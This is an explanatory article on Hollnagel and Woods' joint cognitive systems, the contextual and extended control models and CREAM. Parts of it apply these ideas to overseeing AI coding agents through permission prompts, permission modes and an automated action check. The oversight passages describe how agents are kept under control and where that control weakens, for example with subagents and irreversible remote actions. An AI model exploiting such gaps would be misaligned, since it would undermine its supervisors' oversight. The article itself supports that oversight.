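# Layered control-loop models of joint cognitive systems and the oversight of AI agents

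## Joint cognitive systems, control loops and AI agents

A joint cognitive system is a group of people and machines that an analyst treats as one unit because together they keep a process under control. Examples include a flight crew with its aircraft, and the operators of a power station with the automation in their control room. The psychologists Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed the idea in 1983 and developed it in two books, published in 2005 and 2006. Two associated models describe how such a system keeps control. The contextual control model grades the quality of control, and the extended control model divides control into four loops that run at the same time. Most of the early cases involved autopilots and process plants. The same questions now arise in programming and office work with AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop, choosing and using tools to reach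 a goal someone gave them.

### Control loops, feedback and feedforward

A control loop is a repeating cycle of observing a process, comparing it with a goal, and acting. For example, if a room's thermostat reads 18 degrees and the owner wants 20, the heating comes on, then goes off when the reading reaches 20. This is feedback control, which corrects a deviation after someone or something has observed it. It works without an explanation of why the room is cold, because an open window and a frosty night both show up as a shortfall and trigger the same response.

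Delay is a major weakness of feedback control. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and its thermometer lags ten minutes behind, a room that warms by 0.1 degrees a minute with the heating on will already be at 21 when the reading reaches 20. The heating then goes off and the room cools by 0.05 degrees a minute, so it is at 19.5 by the time the reading falls back to 20 and the heating restarts. The temperature keeps swinging between 19.5 and 21. The overshoot and undershoot equal the heating and cooling rates multiplied by the delay, so doubling either the delay or both rates would double the swing. The size of the error depends on how far the process can move before a correction takes effect, so the same controller can cope well with a slow process and fail with a fast one.

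Feedforward control avoids the delay by predicting a deviation and acting before it occurs. The owner reads that frost is coming and turns up the heating in the afternoon. If the forecast is right, the temperature never drops, despite the lag. If it is wrong, the room overheats, and the controller can detect the mistake only through feedback, so most controllers need both feedforward and feedback.

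### The joint cognitive system

The 1983 proposal responded to problems that computers had brought to control rooms. Baxter (2011), in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, lists the growing complexity of the plants, the poor deployment of new technology (for example, in the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island) and the habit of modelling people as fairly simple information processors. Hollnagel and Woods (1999), in the abstract of the reprinted paper, *Cognitive systems engineering*, contrasted their approach with older studies of people and machines, which focused mainly on the physical and physiological level.

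Their definition of a cognitive system changed over the years. *Engineering Cognitive Systems* (2017) quotes the early version, in which a cognitive system behaves in a goal-oriented way, manipulates symbols and uses knowledge of the world. The definition in the 2005 book, *Joint Cognitive Systems: Foundations of Cognitive Systems Engineering*, no longer mentions symbols. Bade (2008), in *Cognitive systems*, a review of both books, quotes this later version, in which a cognitive system can modify its behaviour on the basis of experience to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends". Roughly, this means that it keeps order where disorder would otherwise grow. The later version defines a system by its ability to keep control and leaves open what it consists of. Most living organisms qualify, as Baxter notes, and so do organisations and some machines. Researchers studying language models can therefore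 ask whether a programmer and an agent keep a project under control without first settling whether the agent understands anything.

The view comes partly from the psychologist Ulric Neisser's perceptual cycle. His *Cognition and Reality* (1976) describes perception as a loop in which people's expectations direct where they look, and what they find changes their expectations and therefore where they look next. Bade reports that Hollnagel and Woods likewise held that people search for and select information and do not merely respond to what a display shows them. If that is right, an operator who has no idea what a machine will do next also does not know where to look.

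A person using an artefact is a joint cognitive system, and so are two people working together, but a person alone is only a cognitive system. In practice, the field studies joint systems that have at least one of Baxter's three features: getting a response takes more than a simple action, the artefact is partly unpredictable, or events move at a pace the user does not set. A person working with a coding agent forms a joint system with all three features.

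The analyst decides where a joint cognitive system ends, based on what the system is for and what the analysis is about. *Work with technology*, a book chapter on joint systems, uses "machine" for anything up to an airplane, a distillation column or a computer network, and "man" for the whole team that the system needs to function. Boundaries also move when work changes. *Flight decks and free flight* examines a plan to give flight crews much of the routing that ground controllers had managed, and concludes that both the boundaries of the joint systems and the demands on control would change considerably. It recommends understanding those changes before studying the effects on pilots' performance. With a coding agent, an analyst who wants to know whether one command was safe may need to include only the programmer, the agent and a laptop. To find out how faulty code reached customers, the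 analyst would also have to include the colleagues who reviewed the change and the servers that tested it.

The main objection to treating a person and a machine as one system is that when the system fails, nobody in particular is responsible. The MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan, in *Automation*, lists "diffusion and abandonment of responsibility" among the ways automation can alienate people from their work. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, reports a related worry, that the human-AI team metaphor may mislead developers into building systems that people lose control of. Xu answers that people must keep the leading role and the final decision.

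That answer has a weakness that Woods had identified forty years earlier. Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, considered a hypothetical expert program that gathers data through its user, works out a solution and leaves the user to accept or override it. The user formally has the final decision, but Woods argued that users may fall into a double bind. They are responsible for the outcome but can only accept or reject a finished solution, so they may end up rejecting everything or, where the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious, overriding nothing. When people refer a problem to a human specialist, by contrast, they usually hand over both authority and responsibility.

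The usual reply to the objection is that an analyst draws the boundary for a purpose. Explaining why a process went out of control requires treating the person and the machine as one system, while deciding who must answer for the damage requires considering the person, the employer and the manufacturer separately. Woods's own case supports the reply, because someone who examines the expert program alone finds nothing wrong with a machine that is usually correct, and sees the double-bind only when the analysis also includes the person using it. But the reply holds only if the analyst keeps to the stated purpose, which a company fails to do when it attributes an accident to "the human-AI team" and so uses an analysis of control to answer a question about blame.

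### Supervisory control

Sheridan had meanwhile described the person's role as supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, edited by Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), reports on a two-day workshop of nine experts, including Woods. It compares the supervisor to a manager who gives staff general directives; the staff turn these into detailed actions and send back summaries. In the strict sense of the term, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through its own sensors and effectors. The supervisor repeats a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene where necessary, and learn from the experience. Feedback is almost immediate within monitoring, slower between intervening and giving new instructions, and slowest between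 learning and the next plan. One supervisor may also look after many low-level loops at once. Sheridan and Hennessy add that such a system can never close completely, because the person must remain able to set subgoals, and that the ability to predict the consequences of an action is fundamental to the notion of control.

### How an AI agent works

An AI agent meets the strict definition. It observes, acts and observes again without waiting for its supervisor, the person responsible for its work while it runs. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for the AI company's coding agent, Claude Code, follows one short job from beginning to end:

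1. A person types a goal, in this case to fix the failing tests in a certain file. The software sends the model this text together with standing instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far.
2. The model's reply contains a tool call, which is a request for the software to do something. Here it is a command to run the tests.
3. The software runs the command and passes the output, three failures, back to the model.
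4. The model's next reply requests the contents of two files. The one after that requests an edit and another run of the tests, and all three pass.
5. The model replies with a message and no tool call. That ends the loop.

The person acted once, and the agent completed three rounds of tool calls. Longer jobs involve dozens of calls. There is no limit on the number of rounds by default, but a developer can set one. A limit of two would have stopped this job before the edit.

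The model by itself only produces text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, holds and runs the tools, manages what the model receives and checks permissions. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of 2026 lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, notes that nothing changes on disk until the harness runs a tool. The slides also cite an experiment in which the software firm LangChain kept the model fixed and changed only the harness, raising the score on a benchmark of 89 terminal tasks from 52.8 to 66.5. LangChain made several changes at once, so the figure does not isolate the effect of any one of them, but the slides attribute the largest share of the gain to a rule requiring the agent to run a verification before it could finish. The original agent had checked its code by rereading it, so in control terms it had often stopped without observing the effect of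 its action.

An agent that operates a screen runs the same loop with other tools. The software sends the model a screenshot, the model returns a click at certain coordinates or some text to type, and the software carries this out and takes a new screenshot. A supervisor can usually tell what a shell command will do by reading it, but has to see the screen to know whether a click at a pair of coordinates will open a menu or submit a payment.

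Agents can also start other agents. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes subagents that do part of a job in a separate context and return only a summary to the agent that launched them. This arrangement is like the staff in Sheridan's analogy, with one more level between the supervisor and the work. Sheridan and Hennessy warned, as a judgement rather than an experimental finding, that activity at other levels of such hierarchies tends to drop out of view. They considered this efficient in normal operation, but said it makes the state of the system very hard to assess when something goes wrong.

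### Permission prompts and permission modes

Supervisors can interrupt this loop after the model requests an action and before the software carries it out. A permission prompt is a request for approval that the software shows at that point. If the supervisor refuses, the refusal becomes feedback in the agent's own loop. According to Anthropic, the model receives it as the result of its tool call and typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed.

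A permission mode settles which actions need approval and from whom. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several for Claude Code, of which these are the main ones:

| Permission mode | What the agent may do | Who or what approves |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Edit files, run commands and reach the network, mostly after asking | The supervisor, action by action |
| Accept edits | Edit files and run common file commands in the working directory without asking | The supervisor, for most other commands |
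| Plan | Read, explore and write a plan, normally without editing the source files | The supervisor, who approves the plan before editing starts |
| Auto | Work without routine prompts | An automated action check: a second model that reviews actions and blocks risky ones |

Another mode bypasses nearly all checks. In recent versions, auto has replaced manual as the built-in starting mode for sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor. Anthropic mentions as one reason that users accept 93% of manual prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* states that three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, return the agent to manual approval by the supervisor. Anthropic also cautions that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

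A single permission prompt comes close to the choice that troubled Woods, in which a person says yes or no to an action that something else worked out. Supervisors of agents can also rewrite a plan before approving it, stop the agent with a keystroke, or type a correction while it works, although the model receives the correction only after the running tool calls finish. Feedback helps only while the result can still be corrected. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that a supervisor can undo the edit, but Anthropic notes that no such copy exists for actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments.

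A permission mode determines only who approves a single action. Someone or something also picks the next command, notices when the work has drifted from the plan, and decides whether the goal was worth pursuing. These tasks recur at intervals ranging from seconds to days. For each task, one can ask who controls it, which layer of control it belongs to, and whether that controller can act before the process has moved on.

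## The contextual control model and its four control modes

A controller can act in time but still choose badly, for example by trying the first remedy that comes to mind. The contextual control model (COCOM) grades how orderly such choices are and links this mainly to how much time the person seems to have. Hollnagel published it in *Human Reliability Analysis: Context and Control* (1993), and he and Woods included a later version in their 2005 book.

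Many earlier models treated an operator's decision as a series of steps in a fixed order, such as detecting a problem, diagnosing it, planning a response and acting. In COCOM the order depends on the context. *Design of Support Systems for Dynamic Decision Making in Airline Operations* (Feigh, 2006) applied the model to managers responsible for large regions or fleets, often with 40 to 50 departures an hour. On a day with few disruptions, a manager might consult colleagues, work out several ways of reducing delays and compare them. On a busy day with major disruptions, the same manager might simply run the whole fleet an hour late. A model with a fixed order of steps could describe the first day, but under it the second would count as a breakdown, even though the manager is still keeping some kind of schedule.

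### Understanding, action and event

COCOM represents work as a cycle. A person's understanding of the situation guides the next action, the action helps produce an event, and the event confirms or changes the understanding. For example, a programmer supervising an AI agent might think a test is failing because of a misspelt file name. The programmer tells the agent to correct the name, the test fails again, and the programmer starts looking for another cause. The cycle combines feedforward control, as when the programmer acts on the suspected cause, with feedback control, as when the second failure leads the programmer to look for another.

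Hollnagel divided the model into competence, constructs and control. Competence has two components, which Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues describe in *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, drawing on the 1993 book. The activity set contains the actions a person can carry out that make sense in the situation. The template set contains the plans, procedures and rules of thumb that can guide those actions. A supervisor's activity set might include refusing a command and undoing an edit, and the template set might include a rule to run the tests before accepting any change. *Modelagem da acao humana*, a set of lecture slides on Hollnagel's work, defines constructs as what a person knows or assumes about the situation. Control is how the person uses competence and constructs to choose what to do next. If a supervisor knows how to undo an edit but doesn't think of it in a hurry, the problem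 is control rather than competence, so another lesson on the undo command might not help.

### The four control modes

Control varies continuously, but Hollnagel marked out four control modes along the scale. Lindbom, Bergström and Henriqson (2012), in *How to assess team performance in terms of control*, reproduce the version from the 2005 book, which distinguishes the modes by four characteristics:

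| Control mode | Number of goals | Subjectively available time | Evaluation of outcome | Choice of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Several | Abundant | Elaborate | From models or predictions |
| Tactical | Several, but limited | Adequate | Detailed | From plans or experience |
| Opportunistic | One or two, competing | Just adequate | Concrete | From habit or association |
| Scrambled | One, not necessarily relevant to the task | Inadequate | Rudimentary | Random |

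A fuller table in Feigh's paper also ranks the modes by how far ahead people look. They look far ahead in the strategic mode, only a short way in the opportunistic mode, and not at all in the scrambled mode.

In *Design of Multi-mode Support Systems for Airline Operations*, Feigh and Pritchett describe how a manager might work in three of the modes. In the strategic mode, a manager might decide to thin out the schedule before a storm arrives, which would shape later decisions. In the tactical mode, the manager follows a known procedure, asks the usual people and gathers little information beyond what the procedure requires. In the opportunistic mode, the manager deals with whatever stands out, such as the flight in the most trouble, and tries another solution only if the first fails to meet minimum requirements. Feigh and Pritchett consider this mode the lowest level of control that software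 can support. For the scrambled mode, Stanton and colleagues give the example of a sudden emergency in which an inexperienced operator acts on impulse or panics.

Feigh and Pritchett also expected the control mode to affect how well a manager could use a computer's recommendations, but had not yet tested this. In the tactical mode, a manager may reject an optimal solution that is hard to understand and prefer a worse but more transparent one. In the opportunistic mode, the manager has no time to describe the problem fully to the software or to check its answer. If Feigh and Pritchett are right, a supervisor short of time would have the same difficulty with an AI agent, because a solution takes just as long to check even if the agent produces it in seconds.

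### What moves control between modes

Hollnagel attributed changes of mode to the whole context, including the person's own condition, but treated subjectively available time as the main influence. According to Stanton and colleagues, how much time a person thinks they have depends on how much there actually is, how fast the process is changing, the person's competence, support from the organisation, and the interface.

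Lindbom and colleagues explain how a shortage of time affects a person's work. People search for less information and may take the first acceptable option. They cannot follow a procedure properly, because working out which one applies also takes time. An alarm or another prominent signal can distract them from their task. Eventually they may have time for only one basic goal, such as avoiding injury.

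To keep control, a person has to evaluate what has happened, choose an action and carry it out before the time runs out:

time to evaluate + time to choose + time to act ≤ time available

If the left side is larger, the person must evaluate less, consider fewer options, act faster or find a way to slow the process down. The first two distinguish the lower control modes from the higher ones. The inequality uses the time actually available, but the mode depends on how much time the person thinks there is. Someone who underestimates the time rushes needlessly, and someone who overestimates it may start a careful comparison that they can't finish before the deadline.

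Each action can also change the time available for the next one. Stanton and colleagues describe an operator already in the scrambled mode. A wrong action takes the operator further from the goal as time passes, so the remaining time seems even shorter and the operator panics. If the operator instead takes a right action, the goal gets closer, and the operator feels less short of time and regains some control.

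A numerical example shows both effects. Suppose a server has 6 gigabytes of free disk space and a faulty program is filling it at 0.1 gigabytes a second. In 60 seconds the disk will be full and the server will stop taking orders. An AI agent asks for permission to compress the old log files, and the disk keeps filling while the agent waits for an answer. The supervisor needs 25 seconds to evaluate the situation, 10 seconds to choose between approving the command and asking for something else, and 5 seconds to reply and let the command take effect. These steps take 40 seconds in total, leaving 20 to spare, so the supervisor can work in the tactical mode.

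The supervisor approves the command, which turns out to be a mistake because the compression program writes a compressed copy of each file before deleting the original, and the copies immediately take up another gigabyte. Meanwhile, the faulty program has written 4 gigabytes. Only 1 gigabyte is left, so the supervisor has 10 seconds to judge the agent's next request, although an equally careful judgement would still take 40. Acting takes 5 seconds, which leaves 5 seconds to evaluate and choose instead of 35. Approving the next command because it resembles one that worked last month would be opportunistic control, and pressing whichever key is nearest would be scrambled control.

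If the supervisor had instead told the agent to delete the old logs, freeing 30 gigabytes, the server would have had 32 gigabytes free and 320 seconds left, which might be long enough to find the faulty program. The right decision would have taken the same 40 seconds as the wrong one, with the same 20 seconds remaining, but it would have multiplied the remaining time by 16 instead of halving it.

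With enough competence, the supervisor who has only 10 seconds could still act in time. Someone who has practised stopping a runaway program might need 3 seconds to recognise the problem, 2 to choose the practised response and 5 to act, which uses exactly the time available. Stopping the program keeps the disk from filling and so removes the deadline. A ready plan is valuable partly because it shortens the time needed to evaluate and choose.

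Hollnagel expected control to move mostly between neighbouring modes, and Stanton and colleagues saw few exceptions among teams running a simulated gas network.

### From control modes to failure probabilities

Hollnagel also used the control modes to estimate how often people would fail. He published the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) in 1998 for uses including risk assessments of industrial plants. Its basic version starts from nine common performance conditions: the organisation, working conditions, the interface and other operational support, procedures and plans, the number of simultaneous goals, available time, time of day, training and experience, and the quality of crew collaboration.

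Bedford and Bayley (2008), in *Sensitivity analysis of the CREAM method for Human Reliability*, describe the steps. An analyst rates each condition and adjusts some of the ratings because the conditions affect one another. The analyst then counts how many conditions improve reliability and how many reduce it, and a chart converts these two counts into a control mode. Each mode has a range for the probability that an action will fail. Bedford and Bayley also worked out how many of the possible combinations of ratings lead to each mode:

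| Control mode | Probability that an action fails | Share of rating combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 0.000005 to 0.01 | 4% |
| Tactical | 0.001 to 0.1 | 52% |
| Opportunistic | 0.01 to 0.5 | 37% |
| Scrambled | 0.1 to 1 | 7% |

The ranges overlap so much that a failure rate often cannot identify the mode. A crew that fails in 5% of its actions could be in either the tactical or the opportunistic mode. The method also fits awkwardly with COCOM, because its count gives available time no more weight than the time of day. The task itself affects the result only by influencing how the analyst rates the conditions. If the ratings are the same, the method assigns the same mode and range to reading a gauge and diagnosing a fault.

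CREAM also has an extended version, which gives 13 types of failure their own starting probabilities and multiplies these by factors for the nine conditions. Bedford and Bayley compared the two versions across all 31,104 combinations of ratings. All 13 probabilities fell within the range for the control mode in fewer than 1% of the combinations, although on average about 70% of the individual probabilities did.

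Changing which conditions lead to which mode would not remove the mismatch, because the scrambled and opportunistic ranges are too narrow. For failures of observation, the highest starting probability is 70 times the lowest. The conditions multiply all of these probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 70 unless a result reaches the ceiling of 1. But the top of the scrambled range is only 10 times the bottom, and the top of the opportunistic range is 50 times the bottom.

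Bedford and Bayley acknowledge that Hollnagel offered his numbers as plausible rather than definitive. He later gave up the method, and in 2012 he added a disclaimer to *CREAM*, a web page about it, calling it obsolete. He objects that the method concentrates on how actions fail rather than how performance varies, examines only the human part of the system, and indirectly supports the concept of "error", which he considers theoretically empty. These criticisms apply more to the failure probabilities than to the control modes, because COCOM describes good performance as well as bad and analysts can apply it to people and machines together.

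### Do the control modes explain performance?

COCOM's explanations can be circular because the definition of each mode includes how people choose their actions. An analyst might claim that an operator pressed buttons at random because control was scrambled, when the only evidence of scrambled control is the random pressing. Lindbom and colleagues, for example, rated teams of fire officers during exercises and found that loss of control corresponded to the opportunistic or scrambled mode. They regarded this as empirical support for COCOM, but they had also used COCOM to define loss of control, so the agreement is weak evidence.

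An analyst can avoid this circular reasoning by predicting the mode from something else, such as a time limit. In *Decision Making During an Airline Rescheduling Task*, Feigh, Pritchett and colleagues asked 16 students to rearrange the flights of a small imaginary airline after a disruption. The students had 3, 8, 13 or 18 minutes, and then rated their own control on a scale from scrambled to strategic. They reported higher control modes with 13 or 18 minutes than with 3. However, the researchers had briefed them on Hollnagel's descriptions of the modes, which may have partly shaped their ratings by leading them to expect this result.

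The link between control mode and solution quality was weaker. Quality did not differ significantly across the self-reported modes overall, and in pairwise comparisons it differed significantly only between opportunistic and scrambled control. On this evidence, time pressure changes how people think they are working, but it remains uncertain how far the control mode determines the quality of the work.

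### Is strategic control always best?

In 1993 Hollnagel described strategic control as "the ideal to strive for", because he expected it to be more efficient and robust. According to Lindbom and colleagues, Hollnagel and Woods no longer suggested in their 2005 book that any mode was preferable to another.

The rescheduling experiment offers some support for the later view. Many of the poorer solutions came from students who reported tactical control when they had only 3 minutes, and the researchers suggested that students had sometimes tried to do more than the time allowed. But poor solutions also came from students who reported tactical control when they had 13 minutes, and lack of time is a less likely explanation for those.

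Feigh also cites older research on decisions under time pressure. Maule and Edland found relatively little evidence for the common belief that more time leads to better decisions. Johnson, Payne and Bettman concluded that rules of thumb can be more accurate under a time limit than the method decision theory recommends.

A thorough method may be useless if it stops halfway. Suppose a supervisor wants to compare four possible fixes on five criteria and needs 3 seconds for each rating. The full comparison takes 60 seconds. With only 20 seconds, the supervisor can complete six ratings, which cover all five criteria for the first fix and one for the second. That gives no basis for comparing either of them with the other two. Rating all four fixes on the most important criterion takes 12 seconds and at least produces a choice.

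People may also choose a lower mode deliberately. Stanton and colleagues describe "explorative control", in which an operator facing an unusual problem uses opportunistic control to try different solutions. A supervisor who lets an agent experiment on a disposable copy of a project is doing something similar, and can do so because a wrong action there does little harm.

The claim that people do best in whichever mode is appropriate is also circular if analysts call a mode appropriate whenever the results are good. The time condition provides a better test, because analysts can estimate in advance how long each way of working takes. With 20 seconds to compare the four fixes, there is time only for the single-criterion method, whether or not it picks the best one. Strategic control is most useful when there is time for it. A supervisor may have that time well before the emergency, while deciding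 which commands an agent may run and what to do if a disk fills up.

COCOM assigns a person or joint system one control mode at a time, so it does not easily describe how such earlier decisions combine with current work. For example, a driver can keep a car steadily in its lane while having no idea which exit to take. A single label, whether tactical or scrambled, would describe either the driver's steering or the driver's navigation, but not both.

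## The extended control model and its four layers

The extended control model (ECOM) describes tasks such as staying in lane and choosing an exit as separate control loops that run at the same time. A driver can do one well while doing the other badly. *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control* (Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, 2003) presented an early version of the model, which came out of a project at the carmaker Saab. Hollnagel and Woods included ECOM in their 2005 book.

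### Why one loop was not enough

A driver may be holding the car's position in its lane and overtaking while also monitoring the fuel and the expected time of arrival. These goals need attention at very different intervals, so a single loop with a longer list of goals would not describe the driving well. If the car drifts sideways at 0.3 metres a second and has 0.9 metres to spare, it leaves its lane in 3 seconds, so the driver has to notice and correct the drift within that time. Checking the fuel every half second would be pointless, because a typical car at 90 kilometres an hour burns less than a thousandth of a litre between checks.

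Hollnagel and colleagues mention earlier analyses that split driving into as many as 1,700 subtasks, but they argue that a model of driving has to represent time, which such lists do not. They say a better model must allow control on several levels at once. It must also treat the driver and the car as one joint system, because some automated functions take control of the car in certain conditions while others run in the background. The driver, the car, or both together can therefore carry out the work of a loop.

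### Tracking, regulating, monitoring and targeting

ECOM has four loops running in parallel, each similar to COCOM's cycle of understanding, action and event (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*). The loops differ in their inputs, outputs and speed.

The tracking layer carries out single actions and keeps them within set limits. In a car, these are the small movements of the wheel and pedals that maintain speed, lane position and the distance to the car in front. The inputs are a target, such as 90 kilometres an hour, and a measurement of the current value, and the output is a correction. Tracking is feedback control. It continues as long as the car is moving, but each correction takes less than a second, and skilled drivers hardly notice making it.

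The regulating layer carries out a short plan by setting targets and limits for tracking. To overtake a lorry, a driver chooses a higher speed, a new position on the road and a point to pull back in. Regulating relies mostly on feedback, with some feedforward, for instance when the driver starts to accelerate before the oncoming lane is clear. A manoeuvre lasts between a second and a minute. Drivers regulate far more often in town than in the country. They must pay attention while doing so, especially if the manoeuvre is unusual.

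The monitoring layer keeps track of the situation and updates the plans. The driver takes in road signs, traffic, hazards, the car's location and its remaining fuel, compares them with the goals of the journey, and might decide to fill up before joining the motorway. Monitoring uses both feedback and feedforward control. Noticing that the tank is nearly empty and looking for a petrol station is feedback, while slowing down because a sign warns of a sharp bend is feedforward. The name "monitoring" can mislead, because the job includes changing plans as well as watching. Some studies call this layer planning.

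The targeting layer sets, ranks and revises goals, including the destination, the arrival time and criteria such as acceptable risk. Targeting takes concentration but happens rarely, mostly before the journey. Hollnagel and colleagues describe it as distinctly open-loop (feedforward) control, because no instrument shows the driver how far the chosen destination is from the right one. Drivers judge their progress loosely, from the estimated distance still to go. If they do not do this regularly, the time, a landmark or a sudden uneasy feeling about where they are may prompt them to do so.

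The table gives the properties that Hollnagel and colleagues assign to the layers, with inputs and outputs based on their diagram:

| | Tracking | Regulating | Monitoring | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Target values and measurements | Plans and nearby traffic | Goals and information about the car, road and traffic | An assessment of the whole situation |
| Output | Corrections to steering and speed | Target values and limits | Plans and objectives | Destination and criteria for the journey |
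| Type of control | Feedback | Mostly feedback, some feedforward | Feedback and feedforward | Feedforward |
| Attention | None | High for uncommon manoeuvres | Low for the car, high for traffic and hazards | High and concentrated |
| How often | Continuously | Very often in town, less often in the country | Regularly for the car, continuously for traffic and hazards | Rarely, mostly before the journey |
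| Typical duration | Under 1 second | 1 second to 1 minute | 10 minutes to the whole journey | Minutes |
| Automation in 2003 | High | Medium | Low | Low |

Some of these entries need qualification. The table lists targeting as taking minutes, but the paper's text describes it as often covering an extended period. Both can be true if the minutes refer to choosing a goal and the extended period to pursuing it. The entry "none" for attention applies to skilled drivers, since a learner may have to concentrate hard just to steer. The last row is dated, because navigation software now plans routes and changes them during the journey, which is part of monitoring.

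Woltjer and colleagues, working from the 2005 book, define the layers in much the same way for airline cockpits. Targeting includes considering another airport, monitoring includes replanning the flight path, regulating includes setting the autopilot's heading or speed, and tracking includes moving the stick, which either a pilot or the autopilot can do.

### One journey through the four layers

Suppose a driver leaves home at 8:50 for a meeting 90 kilometres away. At the targeting layer, the driver sets the goal of arriving by 10:00 without taking risks. At the monitoring layer, the driver plans to take a direct country road, average 90 kilometres an hour and arrive at 9:50. Regulating means choosing a speed for each stretch and overtaking the occasional tractor, and tracking means steering and adjusting the pedals.

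At 9:10, after 30 kilometres, the wheels slip on a patch of ice. The car's stability control brakes individual wheels and straightens the car in less than a second. So far the disturbance has affected only the tracking layer. The driver feels the slide and responds at the regulating layer by slowing to 50 kilometres an hour and leaving a longer gap to the car in front.

The lower speed may make the plan unworkable. It still works only if

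current time + remaining distance ÷ speed ≤ deadline

The remaining 60 kilometres would take 72 minutes at 50 kilometres an hour, so the driver would arrive at 10:22. The driver returns to monitoring and looks for another plan. A gritted main road is 10 kilometres longer but safe at 70 kilometres an hour, so the driver would arrive at 10:10. That is still too late, and driving faster would break the condition about risk. No available plan meets the goal, so the driver has to change it. A passenger rings ahead and moves the meeting to 10:30.

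A slip of less than a second has changed a target that the driver set before leaving home. The slip affected targeting only because the driver could not deal with its consequences at the lower layers. If the main road had allowed an arrival at 9:55, a new plan would have been enough. Hollnagel and colleagues describe the early part of such a chain, in which a safety system's intervention affects regulating and a large disturbance may also affect monitoring.

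New goals pass in the opposite direction. At 9:40, when the driver has covered half of the 70 kilometres on the main road, the client calls to say that the meeting must start at 10:00 after all. With 35 kilometres and 20 minutes left, the driver would need to average 105 kilometres an hour. If the driver accepts the new target, the plan changes from following the lorries to overtaking them. This means higher speeds and smaller gaps at the regulating layer, and less time to correct each deviation at the tracking layer. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so it is 2.25 times as long at 105 kilometres an hour as at 70.

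The client on the phone asked for an earlier start and did not mention gaps or braking. The added danger came from how the driver turned that request into plans and then into target values. Hollnagel and colleagues likewise expect that a new destination or arrival time can lead to riskier manoeuvres. It is safest to interrupt this process at the top layer, where the driver can check whether any safe plan meets the new goal before accepting that goal.

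### How a lower loop runs well on an outdated goal

Goals pass down through the layers, and observations pass up. The driver can pursue a wrong goal without noticing, because each lower loop compares its measurements only with its own target. Suppose the client moves the meeting to a town behind the driver and sends a message that nobody reads. The car stays in its lane, the speed is right, and the road signs match the planned route. Every measurement agrees with its target, although the trip no longer serves any purpose.

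If the driver has to go back the same way, the cost is easy to calculate:

extra distance = 2 × speed × delay in noticing

At 90 kilometres an hour, a ten-minute delay in updating the goal adds 30 kilometres to the trip, counting the drive back. In heavy traffic at 30 kilometres an hour, it would add only 10. Greater speed in the lower loops therefore increases the extra distance caused by an outdated goal, unless the driver also reconsiders the goal more often. Checking for messages every five minutes would limit the extra distance to 15 kilometres at the higher speed.

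Woltjer and colleagues found a similar problem among airline crews in a flight simulator. Crews that industry experts rated more highly moved between the layers more often and more regularly. When crews did not raise observations and decisions to the targeting layer, they could overlook reasons to choose a different runway or airport and continue with unsuitable plans. Less successful crews also had trouble in the other direction, making plans but not always carrying them out. The association does not establish that moving between layers caused the better ratings, since crew skill might explain both, but it is consistent with the model.

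For this reason Hollnagel and colleagues consider control effective only if the joint system is in control at every level at once. They distinguish the act of driving, which means driving well, from its purpose, which is to achieve a goal. The driver with the unread message drives well but does not achieve the goal.

Hollnagel and colleagues say that a driver and car are in control of a situation if unexpected conditions do not arise, or if the driver and car can avoid the unwanted outcomes of such conditions. They explain that the first part refers to an ability to prevent unexpected conditions, so it does not cover a careless driver who merely happens to meet no trouble. An uneventful journey is therefore weak evidence of control, because it may show only that nothing tested this ability.

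The layers also differ from ranks in an organisation. One person can run all four loops, and a junior colleague may be the one who notices that a goal needs changing.

### Using the layers to assess driver support

In the Saab project, Hollnagel and colleagues proposed to evaluate a new function first at the layer it is meant to help, and then to look for effects on the other layers. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, takes over part of tracking, while the driver still chooses the speed and the distance. Evaluating each layer might show that tracking improves because the distance varies less, but that monitoring suffers because the driver, who no longer has a foot on the pedal, takes longer to realise that the road has become slippery. A single score for driving performance could hide both effects if they cancelled out.

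The project also used the model to propose criteria for loss of control. It drew on established methods of risk analysis for a set of possible deviations in performance, classed these as mild, serious or severe, and linked them to particular measurements. Hollnagel and colleagues report no trial of these criteria, so their paper shows how one could test a support function with ECOM but not whether the test works better than existing ones.

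Engström and Hollnagel (2007), in *A General Conceptual Framework for Modelling Behavioural Effects of Driver Support Functions*, considered a wider range of equipment. They used "driver support functions" for anything in the vehicle that supports what drivers do, whether or not it relates to driving, from anti-lock brakes and collision warnings to phones and entertainment. They were also interested in workload management functions, meant to resolve conflicts between the others. In ECOM's terms, such a function might hold back a phone call while the driver is overtaking, because regulating an unusual manoeuvre and talking both need attention. The same call would interfere less on an empty road, where the driver is mainly tracking.

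### Michon's and Rasmussen's levels

In 1985, before ECOM, the Dutch psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels: strategic, for planning the journey; tactical, for manoeuvring; and operational, for handling the controls. Michon's levels are kinds of task, but COCOM uses "strategic" and "tactical" for control modes, which are ways of doing any task.

Michon's operational level corresponds roughly to tracking in ECOM, his tactical level to regulating, and his strategic level to much of monitoring and targeting. Hollnagel and colleagues object mainly to how he connected the levels. Michon wrote that a comprehensive model needs a structure that "enables control to switch from one level to the other". They take this to imply that control resides on only one level at a time, so a driver would stop steering to plan.

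That may be a strict reading of Michon, since a driver's attention can switch to the route while practised steering continues. But the criticism identifies a real gap. A switching model must specify when control moves between levels, and it leaves unclear what happens on a level after control has left it. In ECOM all four loops keep running, so the question is how they affect one another.

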